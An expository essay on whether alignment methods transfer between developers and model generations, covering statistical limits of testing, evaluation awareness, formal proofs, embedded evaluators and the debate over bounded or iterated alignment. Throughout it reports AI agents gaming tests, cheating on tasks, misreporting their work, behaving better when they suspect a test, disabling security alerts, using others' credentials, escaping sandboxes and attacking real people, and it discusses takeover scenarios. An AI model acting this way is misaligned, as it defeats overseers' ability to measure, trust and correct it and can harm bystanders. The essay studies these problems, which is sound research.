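A developer can adopt another developer's method by copying it exactly, with the same data, settings and order of training stages. This option takes the least work, and it is the only one for which the tests run by the developer that solved the problem are direct evidence. But competing developers rarely have the same base model, and they keep much of their training secret. So even a faithful copy of the visible steps is a new experiment, as deliberative alignment was on the older Qwen model.

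Adapting a method means keeping its main steps and finding out by experiment which settings suit the new model. Maiya and colleagues did some of this in advance by having each model write its own reflections. They had in mind Cloud and colleagues' finding that data affects a model differently when the data and the model share an origin. Sharing a way to make data may often be better than sharing the data itself. The adopter needs researchers, computing power and good tests, and it has to know what the method was supposed to change to tell whether its version has worked.

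An adopter rebuilds a method when it takes only the principle, such as "explain the values before showing the behaviour", and designs its own way to apply it. This could work even for a very different kind of model. The adopter avoids some dead ends and knows that someone has succeeded, which may help a lot in a field where people doubt that success is possible. But it has to produce nearly all the evidence of safety itself. If a developer says it has "shared the solution" but has shared only a principle, other developers still have most of the work to do.

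### A pretraining remedy that arrives after pretraining

Suppose a developer finds a remedy that works during pretraining. It mixes in documents that describe AI systems accepting correction and explain why they do, spreading them throughout its model's 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text. These documents make up 1% of the text, or 200 billion tokens. The developer offers the remedy to a second developer, which finished pretraining last month and is about to begin reinforcement learning.

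The adopter would have to restart pretraining to copy the remedy, which could take months and a large part of its budget. It will probably refuse, at least for this model. It could instead adapt the remedy by training the finished base model on the same 200 billion fragments in an additional stage, like the one Li's team used. If each fragment costs as much as in pretraining, the stage adds about 1% to the pretraining bill.

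Whether the late version is good enough depends on the reinforcement learning that follows. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", and the earlier grader-pleasing example follows this pattern. Suppose the adopter's base model shows the habit in 20% of its attempts. Documents throughout pretraining would have cut this to 1%, and late documents cut it to 5%. If the odds still grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, the shares develop as follows.

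| Remedy | Before reinforcement learning | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 61% | 91% |
| Documents after pretraining | 5% | 25% | 67% |
| Documents throughout pretraining | 1% | 6% | 28% |

If the adopter compared the versions before reinforcement learning, it might decide that 5% was close enough to 1%, but the difference is much larger after ten rounds. If the developer that found the solution stops at ten rounds and the adopter continues to twenty, even an exact copy leaves the adopter with 28%. Real training won't be this regular, since the advantage of pleasing the grader can change along the way, but the adopter still has to test the remedy after its own reinforcement learning.

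An adopter could try this first on small models of its own, training some with the documents throughout pretraining, some with them at the end and some without them. It would then put all three groups through its usual reinforcement learning and compare the results. But small models may never learn to please the grader, as Olmo apparently didn't. All three groups would then look fine, and the adopter would have learned little about its large model.

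An adopter that had also finished reinforcement learning would be in a worse position. The late version of o3 had been trained on thousands of documents saying that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, yet it still broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Documents added that late may teach a model what its developer wants without making it care. The adopter would do better to add the documents to the base model and repeat the later stages, which is expensive but cheaper than training a new model from scratch.

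The adopter could also use reinforcement learning for the remedy, rewarding the model for accepting correction in realistic situations, much as OpenAI did with its beneficial traits. This needs no change to the base model, and OpenAI's results suggest that a small share of such tasks can have broad effects. But it relies on a grader, so it is a poor choice if the adopter's main worry is that its model already gives too much weight to graders. For this model, the late documents seem the better choice. For the next one, the adopter can include the documents from the start of pretraining, which will add almost nothing to its training cost.

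## How far a solution can be shown to reach

An adopter that first tries a remedy on small models still has to guess whether it will work on its large one. Every developer faces some version of this gap between evidence and use. A method's actual range is the set of systems and conditions in which it works, and its validated range is the set in which somebody has good grounds to believe it works. The validated level is the highest level of capability in the validated range.

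The validated range depends on the evidence, so it can shrink even if the method and the systems, which alone determine the actual range, stay the same. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to low, citing greater uncertainty after companies had disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

A developer that stays within its validated range may give up some safe uses if the method would have worked beyond it. It is worse to validate a method above its actual limit, which happens when the tests miss something. Developers can also describe their evidence too broadly. Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and amended it three days later to clarify that certain passages covered only failures similar to those already identified in that model, "not all future alignment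 risks". The amended report also explained that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a developer runs n trials of a model and sees no failure. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

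(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because with a higher rate fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 trials would be free of failures. With 3,000 such trials the bound is 0.1%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence takes three million.

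This is about the strongest bound a clean record can support, and small departures from ideal conditions weaken it. If the 300 trials are ten rewordings each of 30 scenarios, and rewording never changes the result, the developer effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. If the checker detects only half of all failures, the bound on 300 trials doubles to 2%. Checkers do miss failures. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and still described its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

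The bound also applies only to the conditions the developer sampled. Suppose 3,000 clean trials contained no impossible tasks, but 1% of tasks in real use are impossible and the model breaks the rules on half of them. It then fails on 0.5% of all tasks, five times the upper bound of 0.1%. Such a gap is plausible. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, quoted by Großmann, noted that the exploit was outside its intended scope, but carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

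The formula has no term for capability. Each model has its own p, so one model could complete 3,000 trials without a failure and its successor could still fail half the time. A developer may have good reasons to expect the successor to behave similarly, such as a nearly identical training setup and a small step in ability. But those reasons must rest on evidence other than the trials, and running another 3,000 on the old model wouldn't strengthen them.

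### Fixed tests, real use and auditors

In December 2026 OpenAI described three ways it measures alignment. It acknowledged that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so any measurement is a proxy for what the company wants to know.

Fixed tests are sets of tasks that OpenAI repeats on each new model. They check, for instance, whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal, hides an obstacle from the user or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, they are good for telling whether a known fault has become more or less common, but they are much worse at revealing faults nobody has thought of. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the internal model the company took offline in July had failed in ways its pre-deployment tests didn't capture, and that the company built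 new tests from those failures.

Monitoring a model during training and real work covers more situations than tests do. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour from one stage to the next, and may change or pause the training run as a result. It also monitors agents working inside the company. When a user told one of them not to send Slack messages, the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts, which few people would have thought to test for.

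Observation also has gaps, because monitors miss some misbehaviour and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. OpenAI's researchers also aren't typical users. When a safeguard blocks a harmful action, it prevents the company from learning what the model would have done next. Comparing models is difficult too, because users and tasks change. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and having several models continue each one from the same point. Where the model uses software tools, another language model imitates the tools' responses.

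OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The auditors are AI systems with a lot of computing power that search for ways to make a model misbehave. An auditor can change the task, see what the model does and adjust its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

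An auditor's discovery proves that a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because the auditor went looking for it. When an audit finds nothing, its value depends on how good the auditor is. The 3/n rule doesn't help, since the attempts aren't a random sample. Still, a long, competent search that finds nothing is probably the best evidence available about rare failures. OpenAI sensibly turns the auditors' findings into new fixed tests, but passing them only shows that a model avoids faults the company already knows about.

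### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore be obviously artificial to the next. Models can recognize even the replayed conversations as tests if the imitated tools make a mistake.

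Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they often notice the test. In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in the real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

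The models' success seems to have depended on how they interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly interpreted it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and took ignoring it to be the right answer.

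The study is small, and Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately. But it rules out a simple correction, such as assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some use for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong failure rates.

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the model is being tested. It found that metagaming increased during some of the capability-focused reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models. If so, developers are making their tests less informative as a side effect of making their models more capable.

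Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 raise the same problem. Rule-breaking in the weakened sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1%, while suspicion of being tested rose. Anthropic had called Mythos 5's own rates of evaluation awareness significant and noted that the model didn't always put this awareness into words. In 96% of attempts in a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

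A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being convinced of it, and the 96% comes from a different test. But suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. If it broke the rules only when it suspected nothing, all the violations came from the remaining 4% of scenarios, and it broke the rules in about 78% of those (3.1/4). If suspicion made no difference, it broke the rules 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspected a test. The sandbox result is consistent with either case, and also with a model that, like OpenAI's, behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested.

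The fall therefore shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves much better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. How much better it behaves in real use depends on how suspecting a test affects its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this effect. Anthropic did report how often awareness of a test seemed to affect a substantive choice in its automated audits, judging by signs inside the model as well as by what it wrote. The table shows those figures beside the sandbox results.

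| Model | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice | Sandbox scenarios with outside credentials or files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score, but one went out of bounds more than six times as often as the other, so greater awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, at least in Opus 5.5. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because the audits and the sandbox are different tests and the score doesn't measure whether awareness made a choice better or worse.

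A more direct method is to change what the model believes and see whether it acts differently. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The good test results of Fable 5.2's twin, Mythos 5.2, may therefore be partly due to it recognising the tests.

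The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average on a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the remaining cases, it had misdescribed its own solution, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

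Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes a similar pattern. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. So a fall in detected cheating may mean that the model has improved, or that it now cheats in ways nobody detects.

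Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight, even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model writes about simulations.

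Tests can still exaggerate a fault. For example, Hacker Opus, the deliberately corrupted Claude described in Astral Codex Ten, helped with terrible requests only when it expected to be graded. But a model that misbehaves whenever it believes a situation is unreal is dangerous if it is bad at telling which situations are real.

### What proofs can cover

A proof can establish something that no number of trials can, namely that a system never does a certain thing. Take a tiny network that receives two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

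y = max(0, 0.4a + 0.3b).

The largest possible value of y is 0.4 + 0.3, so y never exceeds 0.7. That covers infinitely many inputs in one line.

Large networks are much harder to check, and Großmann collects results on how hard. Checking even simple properties of networks made of units like the one above is NP-complete, which means that every known method that works on all of them becomes impractically slow in the worst case as the networks grow. Trying every input is impractical even with 300 on-off inputs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Melo and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable for arbitrary programs. Großmann also cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs.

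In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which is similarly hard, and argues that society will tolerate less and less risk as systems become more powerful, until no one can verify the safety it requires. People would then have to limit capability, accept some risk that they can't verify, or invent a different approach to safety.

The argument about shrinking tolerance is a good one, and under the 3/n rule a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many clean trials. But Yao counts a system as safe only if somebody has proved that it won't cause catastrophe on any possible input. A developer that claims a failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence and under stated conditions, is claiming less than that. People accept some unproven risk with most technologies, too.

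The hardness results also concern only the worst case. A developer needs a proof about only one system, and can choose a system and property that make the proof manageable. For example, it could let an agent delete files only through a short program that refuses every request outside one folder. A proof that the program always refuses such requests holds no matter what the agent asks for.

Unlike test results, such a guarantee still holds when the developer puts a more capable model behind the program. But it depends on the agent having no other way to delete files, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. The guarantee is also narrow. Nobody knows how to write "doesn't act against its developers' intentions" as a formula, so nobody can yet try to prove the property people care about most.

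### Safety cases and evaluators inside the company

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings together the different kinds of evidence but adds no new observations. It is useful because it makes a developer write down the claims its conclusion rests on, so that critics can challenge each one. If the conclusion needs four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is only about 81%. The argument is far stronger if any one of the claims would be enough, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

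Apollo Research will examine four such claims for OpenAI: that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026 to work as embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to a company's internal material. Zvi describes the terms, under which Apollo has a team of six for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

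People outside a company can test a finished model but usually can't see how the company trained it or what it did during internal use. Embedded evaluators can check some of this, so the public no longer has to rely entirely on the developer's word. But evaluators can only draw conclusions about what they have access to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

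Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have the same access as employees. Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of that promise, since the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. The evaluators' findings can still be useful, but a favourable report will support only the claims they were able to examine.

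Evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may also not be enough for the next, as OpenAI warns. Anthropic deals with this by treating the risk argument for each new model as a set of changes to the previous argument. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic left five of its eight main claims unchanged for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepted that greater capabilities had weakened parts of the argument, but said the rest gave more than enough support for its conclusions.

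Zvi thinks this is more or less unavoidable when companies release models so often, but he fears that a company could dismiss each small change as unimportant until the argument is no longer credible. If confidence starts at 99% and falls two points with each release, no single drop looks alarming, but confidence is down to 79% after ten releases. A developer can guard against this by periodically rebuilding the argument from scratch and by stating in advance what result would make it give up a claim.

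That takes time and people, and both are scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and soaring computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are a long engagement by current standards, but by the time Apollo reports, OpenAI may well be training a stronger model that Apollo hasn't seen.

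## Whether a bounded solution is a solution at all

If developers keep moving on to stronger models before anyone has finished checking the last one, a method with a capability limit may seem to buy them only time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, hold roughly this view. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

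1. If a sufficiently capable AI system turns out to be misaligned, people can't undo the failure.
2. Whatever level of capability one developer stops at, someone will build a system beyond it.
3. Success with weaker systems gives little assurance about stronger ones.
4. So a solution that works only up to some level merely postpones the failure.

Yudkowsky sets out all three premises in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a powerful AI that carries out one hugely important task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think the problem is insoluble, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He objects to bounded solutions because they work on the wrong systems. A sponge, for example, is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from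 destroying the world six months later.

### Whether early failures teach enough

Yudkowsky traces nearly all the danger to the need to succeed on the "first critical try". Developers can experiment freely on weak systems, but a bad enough mistake with a strong one leaves nobody alive to learn from it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with people who want to know whether their co-worker Bob would make a safe dictator of their country, and who test him by making him mock dictator of their town. His good behaviour there proves little, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

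Leike and Garriga-Alonso think developers can learn a lot from failures they survive. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and that in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal Anthropic memo about such problems. Within about six months, the company's automated audits rated its newer models as much better aligned, and he says the memo "didn't age well". Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, concludes that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

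Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, makes a similar case in the discussion of his *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In his version, Bob becomes the real mayor of a town, then runs a province, and only much later a country. Barak finds it very unlikely that a series of Bobs would hide their intentions perfectly at every stage. If things end badly, he expects people to have had many chances and missed them all.

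Events in 2026 support Barak on one point, since serious failures did happen early and visibly. Everyone survived the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers have studied Mythos 5's attempts to attack real people. It is less clear that developers are learning fast enough. OpenAI rebuilt its isolation after the July attack, but a research model still reached the internet in September. Progress has also become less smooth since Garriga-Alonso made his argument, because the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models is now falling much faster.

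Yudkowsky replies that even if AI develops gradually, people still have to generalise from systems whose failures they can observe to systems whose failures would kill them. Another participant in the discussion adds that developers can improve their monitoring after every early failure, but its final test comes only when an AI can take over, and missing one failure then would be fatal. This seems right, and Barak himself accepts that if deeply integrated AIs all turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction. So the premise that some failures are final still holds. The last step therefore has to work without a full rehearsal, but that doesn't settle how much developers can learn about it from the earlier steps.

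### Whether someone will always build past the limit

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He expects that two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. If every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

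Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress gives this some support. At that rate, a project with one thirty-sixth of the leader's computing power could train an equally capable model two years later, if it had access to the same improvements.

Yudkowsky infers that the leading developer needs an AI that can perform a "pivotal" act, one that stops everyone else from building a deadly system. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He thinks any AI able to do something on that scale would be dangerous if misaligned, so no weak and harmless system could do it. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter, notes that researchers disagree a lot about pivotal acts. Some would rather rely on many smaller actions that add up over time, and others warn that merely intending a pivotal act could have bad consequences.

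Unlike the other premises, this one is a prediction about what people will choose to do, so people can make it false. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to, and the supplement to their book concludes that the world should back off from building superintelligence entirely. According to *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, they don't deny that weaker AI can be useful, and they express some hope for narrow biomedical systems. If a halt held, a bounded solution could cover every system anyone was allowed to build, and would then prevent the failure. So their argument shows only that bounded solutions depend on people stopping in time.

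Opinions differ on how hard that would be. In a 2026 interview summarized by Reed, an alignment researcher said that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. The researcher was not very worried about the economic cost, because society could spend years learning to use the models it already has. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimates that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Each of these views is one person's guess. A milder measure, such as the waiting period proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wouldn't stop anyone from passing a limit but would leave more time to test models beyond it.

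Carlsmith uses a simple model to explain what restraint adds. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. It has to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak torch to help them see the slime and a heat lamp to melt it, but they also have to stand still while the lamp works. A bounded solution is like clearing part of the cave. It is very useful to developers who can wait, but it may not protect them if another developer moves ahead.

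Even a postponement can be worth having. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AIs before any AI was obviously superintelligent. That is a rough personal estimate, but the reasoning is sound if people use the time well. The word "merely" in the argument's conclusion is justified only if they don't.

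### Whether methods can be extended in small steps

Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. This is the main reason to think that success with weak systems provides little evidence about strong ones. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it gave them a taste for sex and food. Once humans were intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their overriding goal.

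He expects something similar in AI, which he calls a "sharp left turn", when a system becomes good at fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, but its good behaviour fails to carry over. He thinks this is likely because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, while nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards the ones its makers want. Models may therefore score better and better on alignment tests before the turn, giving their makers a false sense of security.

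Yudkowsky adds a rough argument about how many problems are still hidden. If the median problem in order of appearance is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, about half the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after that one. Some models now give deceptive explanations to satisfy human checkers, so on this reasoning many problems are still to come. But this kind of deception has at least begun to appear while people can still correct the models, and some of the other problems may too.

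*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 essay by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, argues that the evolution analogy is weaker than it looks. Most people still want children, and many want their own rather than a stranger's, so what evolution selected for has carried over into modern life fairly well. Clymer also points out that models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in programming and in other languages. A participant in Barak's discussion makes the more general point that new surroundings alone don't give much reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

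Yudkowsky and Soares offer Newton's mechanics as a counterexample. It predicted a huge range of cases very accurately, but engineers who used it to send a spacecraft close to the speed of light would get the wrong result. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Whether a method survives a change of conditions depends on whether the change affects something the method relies on. An AI that can take over has options that no earlier system had, which is a much more relevant change than a move to Australia. Developers can try to test a method by fooling a weaker AI into thinking it has those options, but this tests the method only on an AI they could fool.

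Small steps would help if each change were small enough for the old method to work with minor adjustments. Clymer argues that no system ever has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself, because the overseers improve along with the systems they oversee. A critic of Clymer's essay replied that each level brings different kinds of problems. A model that has learned not to invent facts is a better overseer as a result, but that doesn't teach it how to stop its successor from flattering people. The critic also compared the process to computer security, where decades of fixing flaws haven't eliminated them because people keep adding features that introduce new flaws.

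Observation may not settle this in time. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability levels without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. He also admits people already have most of the early evidence he expects them to get. The premise that methods don't carry over is too strong as a general rule, since many do. It is much more plausible for large jumps in capability, so a developer has better grounds for using a method slightly above its validated level than far above it.

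### Using each generation to align the next

The main argument for bounded solutions is that a safe model can help make the next one safe, so a method that works only up to a limit could be used to raise that limit. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes an early plan of this kind. OpenAI had just formed a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy AI that was as good as a human at alignment research and then have it solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years to align superintelligence.

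Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, still thinks developers can build a model to align a superintelligence for them. The model has to be as good as they are at alignment research, and they have to trust it more than themselves to do it well. He expects to understand what such a model does, since the work is in his own field. He reasons that if humans could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI could too.

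In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025), Garriga-Alonso proposes the same process, with an aligned model X helping people to supervise and align model X+1. He believes this will be fairly easy because models learn what is good and bad from their pretraining text, and further training readily pushes them towards the good. In one experiment he cites, Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help decide a model's rewards, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also argues that models weren't yet clever enough to hide scheming in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen them plan a takeover in that reasoning. The lack of such plans was better evidence in 2025 than it is now, because models have become harder to monitor.

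Garriga-Alonso has also said, in his profile for the MATS research programme, that alignment is "solved for models in the current paradigm". He doesn't extend this claim to future models, which he hopes will stay good while they teach themselves and be able to align their successors.

Clymer describes the steps. Developers start with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning research that would take a human expert a year. They ask these agents to create a system that people can trust with two-year tasks, then ask that system to create the next, and the tasks eventually include work such as leadership and diplomacy. Many one-year agents could split the work of checking a two-year agent. They could also train it on hard forecasting questions about past events whose outcomes they know and it doesn't. The first agents only have to follow instructions on research tasks much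 like the ones they were trained on, and don't have to be trustworthy enough to rule the world.

Such agents could do a lot of work. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the best researchers, each running at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work. But each copy would have worked for the equivalent of only two and a half years, so having many copies helps less if every discovery depends on the one before it. Clymer acknowledges this and suggests that the AIs might help arrange a short pause.

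Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan in a passage of their book that Clymer quotes. They think an AI would have to surpass humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody should trust such an AI before the problem is solved. They say an honest human-level AI would admit that it couldn't do the job. Clymer answers that thousands of agents, each able to do a year of real research, might together outdo the geniuses, even though no single agent was especially dangerous. Another commenter objects that an agent capable of that much research could probably reason about anything, including why it should keep following instructions. In that case, developers would need much of the solution before they could start.

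The plan also requires the AI's research to be good. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite much work on overseeing them, and doesn't know why. He hopes to get around this because researchers can measure progress in several areas of alignment, for instance with automated audits. That would help with research whose results show up in the measurements, but Wentworth worried about research that only looks good.

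### How a small risk grows over many generations

Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned successor without anyone noticing. A commenter on Clymer's essay suggested this figure for the sake of argument. If the risks are independent, the chance that alignment survives ten steps is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82,

so the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. This assumes that the first model is aligned. If there is only a 90% chance of that, the chance of success falls to about 74%. The same commenter warned people not to mistake a first model that isn't yet dangerous for one that is aligned.

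Taking smaller steps doesn't automatically reduce the total risk. Ten steps with a 2% risk each give a total risk of about 18%, and so do twenty steps of half the size with a 1% risk each. If halving the size of a step cuts its risk to a quarter, or 0.5%, the total for twenty steps falls to about 10%.

Correlated errors can raise or lower the total risk. If the only thing that can go wrong is one hidden flaw, which has a 2% chance of existing and would ruin every step, the total risk is 2% however many steps there are. But errors are much more dangerous when a model and its checker share them. A 2% risk per step might come from a model that makes a serious mistake in 10% of steps and a separate checker that misses 20% of those mistakes. If the checker is closely related to the model and shares some of its blind spots, it might miss 60% of them, which raises the risk per step to 6%. If it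 misses all of them, the risk is 10%.

A reader of Leike's essay thinks this is a serious problem for automated alignment research. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times, but that won't expose an error that every copy makes. The reader adds that research involves small judgements at every stage, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, so there is no separate part that people could check themselves.

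The risk may also rise from one generation to the next. An essay on Redwood Research's blog, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, describes how this could happen among AI agents that drift out of alignment. Developers keep correcting the agents they catch, but each correction is slightly less effective than the last. The agents they miss remain, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common. The argument concerns drifting agents, but a chain of models could have the same problem if each generation passes on the faults its checks missed.

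Detection and repair reduce the risk, because a failure that nobody notices at first may come to light later. Suppose developers eventually find and fix three quarters of such failures before they do serious harm. The risk then falls from 2% to 0.5% per step, or about 5% over ten steps. But people can repair a failed system only if it is weak enough. If repair is impossible in the last two steps, the total rises to about 8%, and those two steps account for roughly half of it.

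| Assumption | Chance of failure over ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| One flaw ruins every step or none | 2% |
| Independent risks of 2% | 18% |
| Checker misses 60% of mistakes | 46% |
| Checker misses every mistake | 65% |
| Risk starts at 2% and grows by a quarter each step | 50% |
| Three quarters of failures repaired later | 5% |
| The same, but no repair in the last two steps | 8% |

All these inputs are invented, but the range from 2% to 65% suggests that independent checkers and early repair matter at least as much as the 2% itself. A developer could have another company's model do some of the checking, or have people repeat part of the research without AI help.

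### Three things people call partial

People call a solution partial for quite different reasons, and the all-or-nothing argument doesn't apply equally to all of them.

Some partial solutions are complete solutions to a smaller problem. Capability-bounded and setup-bound solutions are both of this kind, because each makes every system in its class safe. Garriga-Alonso claims such a solution for current models, though the fact that some models still cheat on programming tasks counts against the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that such solutions exist, but they object that the world won't stay within the limits these solutions assume.

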